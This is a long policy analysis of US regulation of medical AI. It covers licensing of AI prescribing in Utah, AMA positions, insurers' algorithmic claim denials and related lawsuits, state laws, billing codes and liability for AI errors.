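Waivers expire, so companies that want a lasting business need a change in the law or a regulator's approval. Four approaches are under discussion.

The Cicero Institute, a policy organisation in Austin, Texas, has drafted a model bill for autonomous AI providers called the AI Medical Services Act. A state that passed such a law would replace a temporary exemption for one company with a permanent category open to any company that qualified. ABC News reports that lawmakers in Iowa, Idaho and elsewhere have introduced bills to license AI medical services.

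The Healthy Technology Act of 2025 (H.R. 238), a bill in Congress, would allow AI to count as a prescriber under federal drug law if the FDA had authorised the software and the state concerned permitted it to prescribe. This would answer Gerke's last question. It would also close the gap in Utah, since a company could no longer rely on the state alone. Much would depend on how the FDA tested the software, because a company might win authorisation for a program that reads images accurately without showing that patients do well on what it prescribes.

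The third approach is to license AI much as states license clinicians. Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, thinks Utah has already gone some way towards "giving something that is not human a medical license". He doesn't oppose AI prescribing, but he wants the standards to be as rigorous as they are for human doctors, who train for years and pass examinations before they practise.

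Utah's agreement already has several features of a licence. The drug list works like a scope of practice, and the first two phases resemble a trainee's supervised years. Doctronic reports to the state monthly, and the state can end the arrangement at any time. But the agreement lacks an examination set and marked by somebody other than the company, and it has no pass mark. Doctronic must track how often physicians agree with the software, but the agreement doesn't specify how often they must agree before the next phase can begin.

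The fourth approach comes from the FDA. In August 2026 the agency published a discussion paper on assessing generative AI devices somewhat as physicians are assessed. The comparison is appealing because a generative model, like a doctor, can give an almost unlimited range of answers to an unlimited range of questions, whereas a program that analyses heart rhythms has a limited range of outputs and its maker can test each kind. Examiners have never been able to test a doctor on everything, so they sample her knowledge, watch her work under supervision and then rely on her to recognise when a case is beyond her competence.

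Software is in some ways easier to examine than a doctor. An examiner could give it the same case a hundred times with small changes, or 10,000 cases overnight. But a good result may mean less, because a model can answer a hard question and then fail on a simple one in a way no doctor would. A doctor who passes a hard cardiology examination can almost certainly do the easy things that nobody tested. A fault in a widely used model could also affect everybody who asks a similar question that day, while a careless doctor harms only her own patients. A company can replace the model that passed with a new version, so a licence or an authorisation would have to specify when the software must be tested again.

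### How the AMA has responded

In June 2026, the AMA's delegates asked only for a study of AI licensing. Three months earlier, Tyroch had proposed a resolution to the AMA's private-practice section calling for model legislation to stop the Federation of State Medical Boards from enabling AI "providers" to gain independent licences. The federation was an odd target, because it is an association of licensing boards and doesn't issue licences itself. A legislature that wanted to prevent such licences would do better to restrict its own board.

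In October the AMA published a framework for agentic AI, which carries out a series of steps towards a goal without a person directing each one. Its principle is that such AI must earn clinical authority through evidence (Bruce, 2026, *AMA: Agentic AI must earn clinical authority through evidence*). The framework uses four questions to guide decisions on liability and licensure, which suggests that the AMA still considered licensing open to debate.

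The same month, the American Medical Association called for "risk-based oversight" of generative AI in a response to the FDA, to protect patients while supporting responsible innovation in devices. The AMA has wanted this since 2019, when it listed the factors that should determine how strictly a system is regulated. They include what people can reasonably be expected to use it for, the evidence that it is safe and works, and how automated it is. By that standard, Doctronic's software deserves closer scrutiny in its third phase than in its first, even if the code hasn't changed.

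Then in November the American Medical Association announced a new policy that AI cannot hold a physician's licence. In a press release headed "don't call it doctor", the association distinguished AI as a tool to support health care from the practice of medicine.

### Can AI earn authority but never a licence?

The October and November positions are compatible if clinical authority means something less than a licence. Some insulin pumps already adjust a patient's dose by themselves, with FDA authorisation for that one task and a clinician's prescription for that patient. Other software could be given authority in the same way, one task at a time, while only physicians held physicians' licences. This also fits the delegates' request in June that autonomous tools work at the direction of the treating physician.

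It works less well for patients who have no treating physician. Suppose a man moves to rural Utah with two refills left and can't find a doctor who is taking new patients. Software could renew his prescription either on its own authority or under the name of a physician he has never met. Her licence protects him only if she reviews his case or stands to lose something when the software is wrong, and in the later phases of the Utah pilot, neither might be true.

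The AMA could argue that a licence is about more than skill, because a physician owes duties to her patients and can lose her livelihood if she breaks them. Software cannot owe those duties, however well it performs on tests, but the company behind it can. States already license organisations such as hospitals and pharmacies, and can close them. A state could license an AI company on similar terms and suspend its product for every patient at once.

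A better argument against licensing AI as a physician is that a physician's licence is very broad. In the United States it generally allows a dermatologist to prescribe heart drugs, and the public relies on her to know that she shouldn't. Evidence that software treats acne well could never justify permission that broad. But this argument hardly applies to a licence that only allows AI to renew prescriptions for blood-pressure tablets. The AMA's headline, "Who can be licensed as a physician? Not AI", doesn't rule out such a narrow licence. However, the AMA distinguishes supporting health care from practising medicine, which suggests that it would oppose one.

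If no evidence could ever justify letting software prescribe for the man in rural Utah, then the promise that AI can earn authority applies only to AI that works for a physician. If evidence could justify it, a public body would have to decide when the software had met the standard, limit what it may do and withdraw permission if it failed. That permission would be a licence in most respects, even if the AMA called it something else.

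### What evidence would be enough

Agreement with physicians, the measure that both companies emphasise, can be misleading. Suppose that 95 of every 100 renewal requests are safe to approve. Software that approved everything would agree with a careful physician 95% of the time but miss every dangerous case. Regulators need to know how often the software approves a request it should have refused, and how serious those errors are. Utah's agreement with Doctronic partly addresses this by requiring the company to report separately how often its software and physicians agree on approvals and on refusals.

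Dangerous requests are rare, so an examiner would have to invent some. She could write several hundred test cases in which the patient shouldn't get the drug, such as a woman who has become pregnant, a man whose kidneys are failing, or a patient like Ruth, whose doctor stopped the tablets. Some patients should volunteer the problem, and others should mention it only if the chatbot asks the right question. Physicians should take the same test under normal working conditions, because the chatbot should be compared with the care that patients receive now.

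The number of real patients also limits what a pilot can show. If the true rate of serious harm is *p*, the chance of seeing none among *n* patients is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is about 5% when *p* is 3/*n*. So if 1,000 patients pass through Doctronic's second phase without serious harm, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 3 in 1,000. If the 500 patients in Nolla's second stage do the same, it could be as high as 6 in 1,000. Ruling out a rate above 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 patients with no serious harm among them.

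A harm rate of 3 in 1,000 would be unacceptable for renewing an antihistamine, but nobody expects antihistamines to be that dangerous. For a blood thinner, the same pilot would not settle whether the rate is that high. It would therefore make sense to grant autonomy drug by drug, starting with those for which even a wrong renewal seldom does much harm, and not to treat a good record on allergy tablets as evidence about the heart drug flecainide.

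None of this would show that patients benefit. People choose whether to use the chatbot, and the state's AI office accepts that those who do may differ from other patients in ways nobody has measured. A trial could deal with this by offering the service to a random half of the patients whose prescriptions are about to run out, while the rest renewed in the usual way. Researchers would compare how many days each group went without medicine, how many people went into hospital and how many were still taking a drug that a full review would have stopped. Physicians would need to review a sample from both groups for the last comparison, because a patient on the wrong drug may feel well.

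Such a trial would be informative even if the chatbot made more mistakes than a careful physician. The chatbot might still leave patients better off if it prevented enough missed doses, or if physicians working through a queue of refills made the same mistakes. The licensing board would have reason to object if the trial found more people on drugs they should have stopped. Before the first unreviewed renewal goes out, the state could publish the level of harm at which it would end the pilot, so that neither side could change the standard after seeing the results.

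## Can insurers' algorithms be made to answer to physicians?

Doctronic needed a waiver from Utah's licensing law before its software could renew prescriptions. An insurer needs no such waiver to use software in coverage decisions, because it decides what to pay for and leaves treatment to the doctor. In a 2025 AMA survey, 61% of physicians were worried about insurers' growing reliance on AI for these decisions, according to TechTarget's *AMA takes aim at AI prior auth*.

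Their main complaint is about prior authorisation, the requirement that an insurer approve a treatment before paying for it. It is especially common in Medicare Advantage, in which the US government pays private insurers a fixed amount per person to cover people who would otherwise use traditional Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans. Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, reports that Medicare Advantage insurers made nearly 50 million prior authorisation decisions in 2023, almost two per member, compared with fewer than 400,000 in traditional Medicare.

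### Where software enters the process

An insurer first has to choose which services need its approval, and software can help. CVS, which owns the insurer Aetna, developed a program that suggested concentrating on requests with "a significant probability to be denied", according to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Refusal of Recovery* (2024).

Suppose Ruth's hospital now asks her insurer to pay for a place in a nursing facility. Software compares the request with the insurer's criteria and may approve it within seconds. It may also ask for more records, which keeps Ruth in hospital although nobody has refused the request. If the software doesn't approve it, a nurse usually reviews it, then a medical director, who is a doctor working for the insurer. Software can select the evidence they see or recommend a denial. In April 2021 a UnitedHealthcare committee approved such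 a tool after hearing that it cut six to ten minutes from the average review. The reviewer still had to verify that the main evidence was acceptable.

Once Ruth is in the facility, software can predict when she should leave, as her insurer's program did. It can also predict whether she will appeal a denial. In December 2022, a UnitedHealthcare working group explored using machine learning to identify which denials patients were likely to appeal and which appeals would succeed. An insurer could use those predictions to correct bad denials before sending them, or to deny care mainly to people who won't appeal.

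Insurers can also use software to check the bill after treatment, which is separate from prior authorisation. Cigna used its system this way, and that system did most to start the physicians' campaign.

### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

Cigna covers or administers health plans for 18 million people. Its PxDx system, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis", lists tests and treatments and the diagnoses for which Cigna considers each acceptable. If a bill doesn't match the list, the software marks it for denial, and a medical director signs the denials in batches. ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, reported from internal documents that Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

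At that speed, a doctor can sign 3,000 denials an hour. One doctor could have signed all 300,000 in 100 hours, or two and a half working weeks. Cigna would have needed about 75 doctors working full-time for the two months to spend five minutes on each patient's file. A signature is therefore weak evidence that a doctor used any judgement about the patient.

A list of the diagnoses that justify each test can't anticipate every good reason for ordering one. Cigna could argue that its doctors exercised their judgement when they drew up the list, and Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive whose team built the system, told ProPublica that it merely identified claims the company had a right to deny. But Cigna refused to pay for a $350 blood test that confirmed a lack of vitamin D in Nick van Terheyden, a physician with persistent bone pain. When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor did look at the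 case but made much the same mistake as the batch process. The doctor upheld the denial because van Terheyden's records showed no earlier deficiency, although he could hardly have documented one without a test. An independent reviewer ruled for van Terheyden seven months after the test.

The system depended on denials being cheap to process. In 2014 Cigna estimated that adding a test for nerve damage to the list would produce 17,800 more denials a year and save about $2.4 million, or $135 per denial. Former executives said an ordinary denial, which involved a nurse and a doctor, could cost a few hundred dollars to process, so adding the test saved money only if nobody read the files. A law requiring doctors to read them might lead insurers to pay most small claims without review, as Cigna had been doing with the nerve test.

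Cigna told ProPublica that its system speeds up payment for routine screenings, and that the review comes after treatment, so it doesn't deny anyone care. It said it was "incorrect" that its doctors reject cases without examining them. In court it described the article as "misleading and inflammatory", according to InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*. Cigna (2025) also denies that PxDx is an "algorithm". If it is a simple matching list, a law that covered only AI might not apply to it.

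Patients sued Cigna in California in 2023, arguing that their plans promised a decision by a medical director. Cigna replied that medical directors did decide, since they approved or denied the claims. The US District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss* (2025) rejected this reading. The judge held that a plan requiring a medical director's decision doesn't let an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". He also held that the alleged conduct would violate a California law that lets only a physician or another competent licensed professional deny care as medically unnecessary.

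At that stage the judge had to treat the patients' account as true, and a trial may show otherwise. Cigna had already produced evidence that PxDx never processed the claims of three of the six plaintiffs, including Suzanne Kisting-Leung, after whom the case is named. The judge dismissed those three plaintiffs' complaints about the system and all six plaintiffs' claims for unpaid benefits. In August, the parties' *Joint Stipulation* (2026) proposed a deadline of 29 October for the remaining plaintiffs to ask to represent a wider class of patients. A similar suit is under way in Connecticut.

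### UnitedHealth and nH Predict

The program that ended Ruth's coverage resembles nH Predict, which UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth built on a database of about six million patients. Potter describes Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old from Wisconsin who broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died. His estate leads a class action alleging that the company used nH Predict to deny coverage in breach of patients' insurance agreements.

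UnitedHealth disputes this. A spokesperson for Optum, another UnitedHealth company, has said the tool is not used to make coverage determinations, according to Becker's *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*. That could be literally true even if the prediction usually determined the result. Potter cites internal documents in which naviHealth set a 2023 target of keeping stays within 1% of the predicted length, and staff who missed it risked discipline. For a 17-day stay like Ruth's, 1% is about four hours. The target presumably applied to averages across many patients, but employees could meet it most safely by following the predictions.

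The judge dismissed several of the patients' claims because federal Medicare law overrides them, but let them argue that UnitedHealth broke its contract. The company's plan documents said that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make decisions. The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (March 2026) requires UnitedHealth to hand over documents on how the tool works and whether its designers meant it to replace physicians' decisions. The company must also disclose the savings it expected from buying naviHealth, how it evaluated and paid the staff who recommended care, and what its internal AI review board did. It can keep the source code secret. The court has not decided whether nH Predict made coverage decisions.

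The patients want compensation for premiums they say were too high for the service they received (*Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion for Leave*, 2026). In August UnitedHealth asked to add a defence based on the filed-rate doctrine, which limits courts' power to second-guess prices filed with a regulator. The patients objected that the request came too late. *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (Elkins, 2026) gave the patients until 31 December 2026 to ask for class-action status and set a trial-ready date of about 6 December 2027.

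Both lawsuits depend heavily on what the insurers promised their members. An insurer that loses could pay damages and then remove the promise from next year's documents, unless a law requires a clinician to make the decision.

### What the Senate investigation found

The Senate subcommittee's majority staff examined more than 280,000 pages from UnitedHealthcare, Humana and CVS, which together covered nearly 60% of Medicare Advantage members. They focused on post-acute care, which patients receive after leaving hospital. UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for this care rose from 10.9% of requests in 2020 to 22.7% in 2022. Its denial rate for nursing facilities in 2022 was nine times the 2019 rate.

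UnitedHealthcare was automating its reviews during the same years, but the timing doesn't prove that software caused the increase. An internal test provides more direct evidence. When the company tried out an automated model in early 2021, reviews became faster and denials rose. According to the minutes of a company committee, denials rose because the original reviewers had missed evidence against some requests. If so, the software was catching mistaken approvals. Independent physicians could have checked this by rereading a sample of the cases.

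CVS tested a model designed to "Maximize Approvals" and found that it threatened profits by approving too many requests the company thought it should deny. CVS's denial rate for post-acute care stayed fairly stable, but the number of post-acute requests that needed its approval rose by 57.5% while its membership grew by about 40%. The company could therefore refuse more care without raising its denial rate.

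At Humana, the denial rate for long-term acute care hospitals, the most expensive kind of post-acute care, rose by 54% between 2020 and 2022. The rise followed training sessions in which a senior medical director taught reviewers how to evaluate these requests and explain denials. The subcommittee had no evidence of how much Humana used automation to deny care. If the training caused the increase, a rule requiring physicians to review AI recommendations would not have prevented it, because physicians were already making the decisions.

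*Blumenthal & Hawley Press Medicare Advantage Insurers About Refusal of Care*, a 2026 release from Senator Richard Blumenthal's office, gives more recent figures, citing two reports by the US health department's inspector general. Humana denied 72% of requests for inpatient rehabilitation, compared with an average of 41% at 16 smaller insurers. nH Predict probably doesn't explain this gap, because UnitedHealth has given the Minnesota court evidence that naviHealth doesn't use the tool for inpatient rehabilitation.

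### Why successful appeals don't give the error rate

According to Potter, the lawsuit against UnitedHealth alleges that only about 0.2% of patients appealed their denials, and that about 90% of the appealed denials were overturned. On those figures, 100,000 denials would lead to 200 appeals, of which 180 would succeed, and nobody would re-examine the other 99,800 denials. The figures therefore don't show that the nH Predict algorithm has "a 90% error rate", though many people have since repeated that claim.

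If a fraction *a* of denials are appealed and a fraction *s* of those appeals succeed, then at least *a* × *s* of all denials were wrong, assuming that appeals reach the right answer. If every unappealed denial was also wrong, the share rises to *a* × *s* + (1 − *a*). For the lawsuit's figures, the range is 0.18% to 99.98%. Potter also reports that across Medicare Advantage in 2023, insurers denied 3.2 million requests, patients appealed about 12% of the denials, and more than 80% of those appeals succeeded. At a success rate of 80%, between 9.6% and 97.6% of the denials were wrong.

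People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, which would make the success rate higher than the overall error rate. But some patients with strong cases are too ill to appeal or don't know they can. A successful appeal doesn't always mean the first decision was unreasonable, because the doctor may have sent new records. And van Terheyden's first appeal failed even though he was right.

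A better method is to take a random sample of denials, including those nobody appealed, and have physicians review them. The inspector general did this for a week of Medicare Advantage decisions from June 2019 and found that 13% of the denied prior authorisation requests met Medicare's coverage rules. That is far below 90%, but if the same share applied to the 3.2 million denials in 2023, insurers would have wrongly refused more than 400,000 requests.

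### What the AMA wants from insurers

In *AMA adopts policy calling for more oversight of AI in prior authorization*, the American Medical Association (AMA) supported software that speeds up approvals and reduces paperwork. Its demands mainly concern denials. The 2024 policy that Tyroch reprints requires a physician to review any recommendation by software to limit or deny care, both at the first decision and on appeal. The physician must be licensed in the patient's state and belong to the specialty that usually treats the condition. Before the insurer refuses, the patient's own doctor must be able to discuss the case with that physician.

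The conversation would probably achieve more than the signature. A dermatologist can sign 3,000 skin-treatment denials an hour as easily as any other doctor, but she wouldn't have time to discuss them all. However, the insurer only has to offer the discussion, and the patient's doctor may not take it up. Ruth's doctor might well spend ten minutes arguing for another week in the facility, but few doctors would do so for a $350 blood test.

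The AMA also wants insurers to publish their approval, denial and appeal rates, with information about the patients affected, and to audit their systems regularly. In June 2026 it added that audits should follow any significant change to the model, its training data or the clinical guidelines, with a comprehensive review every year. Auditing after each significant change makes sense because a software update could change thousands of decisions without any announced change in coverage. The announcement didn't specify whether the insurer or an outsider should carry out the audits. The AMA also wants insurers to disclose the clinical logic and data behind a denial. *AMA adopts new prior authorization reform policies during Annual Meeting* describes an earlier policy, which calls for denial letters to explain what further information would win approval and which alternatives the plan covers.

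Two parts of the 2024 policy go too far if read literally. Under the first, automated systems should never create barriers to needed benefits by increasing denials. Depending on who decides what is "needed", this could rule out software that correctly finds more requests for useless or dangerous treatment. Under the second, insurers should not base decisions on algorithms developed from "similar" patients. But the clinical guidelines that the AMA wants insurers to use also rest on studies of similar patients. A more defensible rule would let an insurer consider the prediction for Ruth but require the insurer to explain why the prediction fits her, given that she fainted last week and lives alone.

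If software can approve care but not deny it, and it approves 80% of requests, the doctor reviewing the rest knows that each one failed the automatic check. The Senate subcommittee warned that reviewers may feel pressure to follow the software even in this kind of system.

### The insurers' case

Insurers mainly argue that their systems save time and money and prevent wasteful care. UnitedHealthcare told ProPublica that its technology makes "fast, efficient and streamlined" decisions. Patients benefit when software approves treatment in seconds instead of days. Requiring a physician to review denials needn't slow those approvals, but it would delay some refusals, and a patient may have to wait in hospital for the answer.

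Muney's argument about cost is harder to dismiss. He told ProPublica that reviewing each PxDx denial by hand would require many more medical directors and raise administrative costs. He also argued that the system stops payment for unnecessary or even harmful care, and that everyone benefits when costs fall. Doctors do order useless tests, and they earn money from some of the treatments insurers refuse, so the treating doctor's opinion can't settle every dispute.

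But insurers don't necessarily pass on what they save. A Medicare Advantage insurer receives a fixed payment for each member, so when it refuses a nursing-facility stay, it keeps the money unless it spends it on lower premiums or extra benefits. Even a correct denial may therefore save taxpayers nothing. Blumenthal and his fellow senator Josh Hawley cite a projection that the government will spend $76 billion more on Medicare Advantage members in 2026 than it would if they had traditional Medicare.

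All three insurers in the Senate investigation insisted that only human reviewers could issue a final denial. The AMA defends much the same principle, but an insurer could follow it and still do everything the subcommittee criticised.

### What the law requires

State medical associations have turned part of the AMA's policy into law. Pierce reports in *AI Coverage Decisions Need Physician Review, New AMA Policies Assert* that the California Medical Association sponsored SB 1120, in force since January 2025, and that the Texas Medical Association backed SB 815. The federal government sets separate rules for Medicare.

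| Rule | Who must decide on a denial | Limit on software | Which patients it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMA policy | A physician of the relevant specialty, licensed in the state | May not replace a physician's review | None, because it isn't law |
| California, SB 1120 | A physician or another competent licensed professional | May not deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity | Members of state-regulated plans |
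| Texas, SB 815 | A qualified human reviewer | May not make a denial "wholly or partly" | Members of state-regulated plans |
| Medicare Advantage rules | A physician or another professional with relevant expertise | A predicted length of stay may not end coverage by itself | Medicare Advantage members |
| WISeR | A licensed clinician | May screen requests, but a clinician must confirm a refusal | Traditional Medicare patients, for certain services in six states |

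SB 1120 covers algorithms and other software tools as well as AI, so an insurer can't escape it by calling its system a matching list. The software must also use the patient's own medical history and circumstances, not only group data. Texas's wording may be stricter, because one could argue that software partly makes the decision when it recommends a denial and a doctor accepts it. An insurer would reply that a recommendation isn't a decision, and the Texas Department of Insurance, which can audit insurers' systems, will have to take a position. Arizona addressed automatic signatures more directly in a 2025 law, HB 2175, which requires a medical director to review each denial individually, use independent medical judgement, and not rely solely on anyone else's recommendation.

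None of these state laws would help Ruth, because she has Medicare Advantage and federal law overrides most state regulation of those plans. State insurance laws also generally don't apply when an employer pays its workers' medical bills itself and hires an insurer only to administer the plan. Most Americans with employer insurance are in such plans.

Ruth has some federal protection. Since 2024, Medicare Advantage insurers have had to follow traditional Medicare's coverage criteria and base decisions on each patient's circumstances. The agency that runs Medicare said in guidance that year that insurers may use software to help predict how long a patient needs care, but can't end coverage on the prediction alone. To rely on this guidance, Ruth would have to show that the reviewer only followed the prediction, but she can't see how long the reviewer spent on her file.

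In January 2026 the same agency brought AI-assisted prior authorisation into traditional Medicare through the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model. The model covers services the agency considers prone to waste or abuse, such as skin substitutes and some knee operations. Private technology companies screen the requests, and only a licensed clinician may refuse one. But the companies earn a share of the money Medicare saves, which gives them a reason to refuse borderline requests. TechTarget reports that Senate Democrats have introduced a resolution to undo the pilot.

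There is little public evidence that any of these rules has reduced wrongful denials. Humana denied 6.3% of requests for nursing facilities in 2022 and 13.5% in June 2024, five months after the stricter Medicare Advantage rules took effect. The rules evidently didn't prevent a large increase, though two figures from one insurer can't show what would have happened without them. Regulators also lack the data to notice such changes quickly. In 2024 the subcommittee recommended that Medicare collect denial figures for each type of service and audit insurers whose rates jump. In 2026 Blumenthal and Hawley were still complaining about gaps in reporting.

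### What professional bodies could still ask for

The AMA could ask for a minimum review time or a limit on how many denials a doctor may sign in an hour. A five-minute minimum would allow at most twelve denials an hour. A doctor could still leave a file open without reading it, so the insurer should also record which documents she read. Some insurers already collect much of this information. Cigna, for example, gave its medical directors a monthly scorecard showing how many PxDx cases each had handled.

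Insurers could also log how often reviewers override a recommendation to deny. Since a low override rate proves little by itself, regulators would also need an independent check. Every year, they could draw 500 denials at random from each large insurer, including those that nobody appealed, and pay outside physicians to review them. If 13% were wrong, the margin of error would be about three percentage points, which is precise enough to identify an insurer whose error rate was twice its competitors'. The same check would also catch bad denials by doctors who had never used AI.

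Reviewers also need to be able to disagree with the software without risking their jobs. A legislature could ban insurers from disciplining staff who depart from a predicted length of stay, or from paying staff according to how much care they refuse. The Minnesota court has ordered UnitedHealth to disclose how it evaluated and paid the staff who recommended care, so the lawsuit may show how much difference these incentives made.

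The AMA could address insurers' medical directors without waiting for legislation. Medical directors are physicians, and the AMA writes the profession's best-known code of ethics. It could declare it unethical for a physician to sign a denial without reading the patient's record, and ask state licensing boards to discipline those who do. Some boards might refuse, because states have disagreed about whether deciding on coverage counts as practising medicine. But an insurer that depends on a few doctors to sign tens of thousands of denials a month would have trouble replacing them if their licences were at risk.

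## Can payment and liability rules keep physicians in charge?

Insurers also set the price of each service they cover, and the price can determine whether a clinic pays a physician or a software company to provide it. The AMA has unusual influence over these prices because it maintains the main set of billing codes and advises the government on what each service is worth.

### How a service gets a code and a price

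A company or specialty society that wants a new CPT code applies to a panel that the AMA's board appoints. Before granting a permanent code, the panel looks for good evidence that the service works, wide use by clinicians, and FDA clearance for any device involved. Newer services can get a temporary code, which has no standard price. Each insurer decides what to pay, so an AI service can have a code and still not be paid for.

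Medicare's price for most physician services comes from a formula:

price = (physician's work + practice expenses + malpractice insurance) × conversion factor

The items in brackets are points, and in 2026 each point was worth about $33, before adjustments for local costs. Medicare would pay about $53 for a service with 1 point for work, 0.5 for expenses and 0.1 for insurance. An AMA committee, whose members mostly come from specialty societies, recommends how many points a service should get. Medicare makes the final decision but usually follows the committee's advice, and many private insurers base their own prices on Medicare's.

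The formula suits a physician's time better than software. A program may cost millions of dollars to develop and a few cents for each additional use, and Medicare can't determine what one use is worth from either figure. It has treated most software as overhead, like a clinic's rent, while paying separately for some AI services. In 2025 it was still asking for advice on a consistent approach.

Physicians who use AI to work faster may also lose money, because the points Medicare assigns to their work depend partly on how long a service takes. In 2026 Medicare cut those points by 2.5% for most services that it doesn't pay for by time, on the assumption that physicians had become more efficient.

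### Eye screening without an eye doctor

Diabetes can damage the retina long before a patient notices anything, so people with diabetes need regular eye examinations. LumineticsCore, a program from Digital Diagnostics, lets family clinics do the screening. An assistant photographs the patient's eyes, and the software reports whether the patient should see a specialist. The FDA authorised it in 2018 for use without a clinician interpreting the photographs, and since 2021 clinics have been able to bill for this kind of service under CPT code 92229. A separate code covers remote interpretation of the photographs by a physician or another qualified professional.

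Suppose an insurer pays a clinic $45 for each automated screening. The clinic pays the software company $25 and spends $5 on an assistant's time, which leaves $15. With 1,000 patients a year, it makes $15,000 without using any physician time, which is enough to pay for a $10,000 camera in the first year. If the clinic also had to pay an ophthalmologist $20 to confirm each result, it would lose $5 per patient and would probably stop offering the service.

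A rule that requires physician review therefore needs funding. In this example, the insurer could keep the ophthalmologist involved and preserve the clinic's profit by paying $65. Whether her review is worth $20 a patient depends on how many mistakes she corrects. Patients would also have to wait for her answer, whereas the software can give them a result before they leave, so the clinic can book a specialist appointment while they are still there.

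### The AMA's conditions for payment

The AMA's 2019 payment policy, H-480.939, requires AI to be clinically validated, supported by high-quality evidence and compliant with the law, including licensing law. It also requires AI to fit "clinical decision-making that is familiar to physicians", as Tyroch's reprint shows.

The licensing condition could be the most powerful. If a state regarded diagnosis by software as unlicensed practice, insurers that followed the AMA's policy would refuse to pay, and the product might fail without anybody going to court. But a state can remove the obstacle by changing its law, or argue that a waiver like Utah's has already done so. The condition about familiar decision-making is harder to justify, because it could rule out payment for software that predicts heart failure from a pattern no cardiologist can see, even if a large trial showed it saved lives.

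None of these conditions requires a physician to review the result, so an insurer could meet them all and still pay for eye screening whose results no doctor reviews. The AMA could add its 2024 rule on the qualified human to the list, but insurers would then have to stop paying for 92229 as it now works, even though the AMA's own panel created that code.

The AMA's demand that insurers refuse to cover AI sold under a gag clause is a better use of payment. Such a clause stops a hospital or physician from disclosing flaws, malfunctions or harm to patients. An insurer can ask to see the contract before it pays. The AMA would also make whoever imposes or enforces a gag clause liable for any harm.

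### Who pays when the software is wrong

A patient who sues a physician for negligence has to show that the physician owed him care, fell below the standard of a reasonably careful colleague, and so caused his injury. In a product liability claim against a manufacturer, the patient usually has to show that the product was defective. *The liability battle over medical AI is coming* (Tanner, 2026) quotes Brian Anderson, who heads the Coalition for Health AI, as saying that in most US states the health care provider is "the liable party" when an AI tool contributes to harm.

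Daniel, an invented patient with diabetes, has fragile new blood vessels in one retina. Prompt treatment would probably save his sight, but he doesn't get it, and a year later he is blind in that eye.

Suppose first that the software reported no disease, and an ophthalmologist looked at the photograph and agreed. If other experts say that a careful ophthalmologist would have seen the vessels, she is probably liable. Relying on the software is a poor excuse, because her job was to check it. If the signs were too faint for most specialists to notice, she probably met the standard of care, and Daniel would have to sue the developer instead.

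A developer could argue in its defence that the physician made the final decision. *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports that the developer of a screening tool for heart abnormalities escaped liability in an Alabama wrongful death case because its licensing agreement left final medical decisions to doctors. Software companies therefore have their own reason to welcome a human in the loop, because statements that the physician always decides may help them in court.

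In another version, the software correctly reported disease, but the ophthalmologist mistook the vessels for a flaw in the photograph and sent Daniel home. He has no claim against the developer because its product worked. He must instead show that the ophthalmologist's reading was unreasonable, and the record that she dismissed the software's warning will help him. A court could easily be too harsh on her, because judges and juries would mostly see the cases in which she was wrong to disagree with the software. Even if nine in ten of her disagreements were correct, those nine patients would have no reason to sue.

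Psychiatrists face the same problem with software that predicts suicide. In *Liability and Standard of Care in AI-Driven Psychiatric Practice*, Madeira, Águas and colleagues (2026) expect that courts will have to decide whether a psychiatrist who departed from a recommendation showed prudent judgement or negligently ignored an available tool. They point out that clinicians may feel exposed to liability whether or not they follow the software.

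Finally, suppose that Daniel's clinic used the autonomous service, which reported no disease, and nobody else looked at the photograph. He might have a claim against the clinic if its staff took bad photographs, or against his family doctor if she ignored his complaints about his vision. Otherwise he has to show that the software was defective, which is difficult because one missed case proves very little. In the trial that supported its authorisation, the software detected about 87% of patients with disease, so it would miss about 13 in every 100 such patients while working as its maker had promised. US courts have also disagreed about whether software counts as a product. Of the three Daniels, this one could most easily end up without compensation, although his photograph and the wrong answer may have been the same as the first Daniel's.

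### Moving the risk to developers

H-480.939 covers this last case. It would make developers of autonomous systems liable for harm that results directly from system failure or misdiagnosis. Under the policy, developers should also carry malpractice insurance and accept the liability in their contracts with users. Digital Diagnostics has done this for its eye screening. Doctronic has also obtained malpractice insurance, and Anderson told Tanner that this might be a sign that more technology companies are accepting a share of the risk.

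It is unclear whether "misdiagnosis" covers every wrong answer or only those that a defect caused. If it covers every one, Daniel gets compensation without having to prove a defect, but the company becomes an insurer of its own results. If one screening in 50,000 led to a payment of $500,000, each screening would cost $10 more, and a $45 service might remain viable. At one in 5,000, each screening would cost $100 more, and the service would close or become much more expensive. Medicare's formula includes malpractice insurance, but the money goes to the clinic that sends the bill, so the developer would have to recover its costs through the fee it charges the clinic.

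The AMA has a separate rule for compulsory AI. If a mandate to use a system "prevents mitigation of risk and harm", whoever issued the mandate must bear all applicable liability. A hospital that made its ophthalmologists accept the software's answer would clearly have to pay for the harm to Daniel's eye. But most hospitals would formally allow them to disagree, and could then argue that the mandate hadn't prevented them from mitigating the harm. The rule would protect physicians much better if it also covered hospitals that allow disagreement but leave no time for it.

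In November 2026 the AMA adopted broader wording. According to Bettelheim, it holds that hospitals, health systems, insurers and technology vendors should be responsible for harmful errors that result from AI products they require physicians to use. The AMA also called for state and federal laws to protect physicians from liability when AI they used as intended injures a patient. It wants these laws to require AI companies to carry adequate insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance.

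The protection depends largely on what "as intended" means. The ophthalmologist who agreed with the software's wrong answer used it as intended if its purpose was to give her an opinion. If its instructions required her to examine every photograph independently, she used it as intended only if she did so, and a court would again have to judge how carefully she looked. A developer could also remove the protection by writing instructions that no busy clinic can follow.

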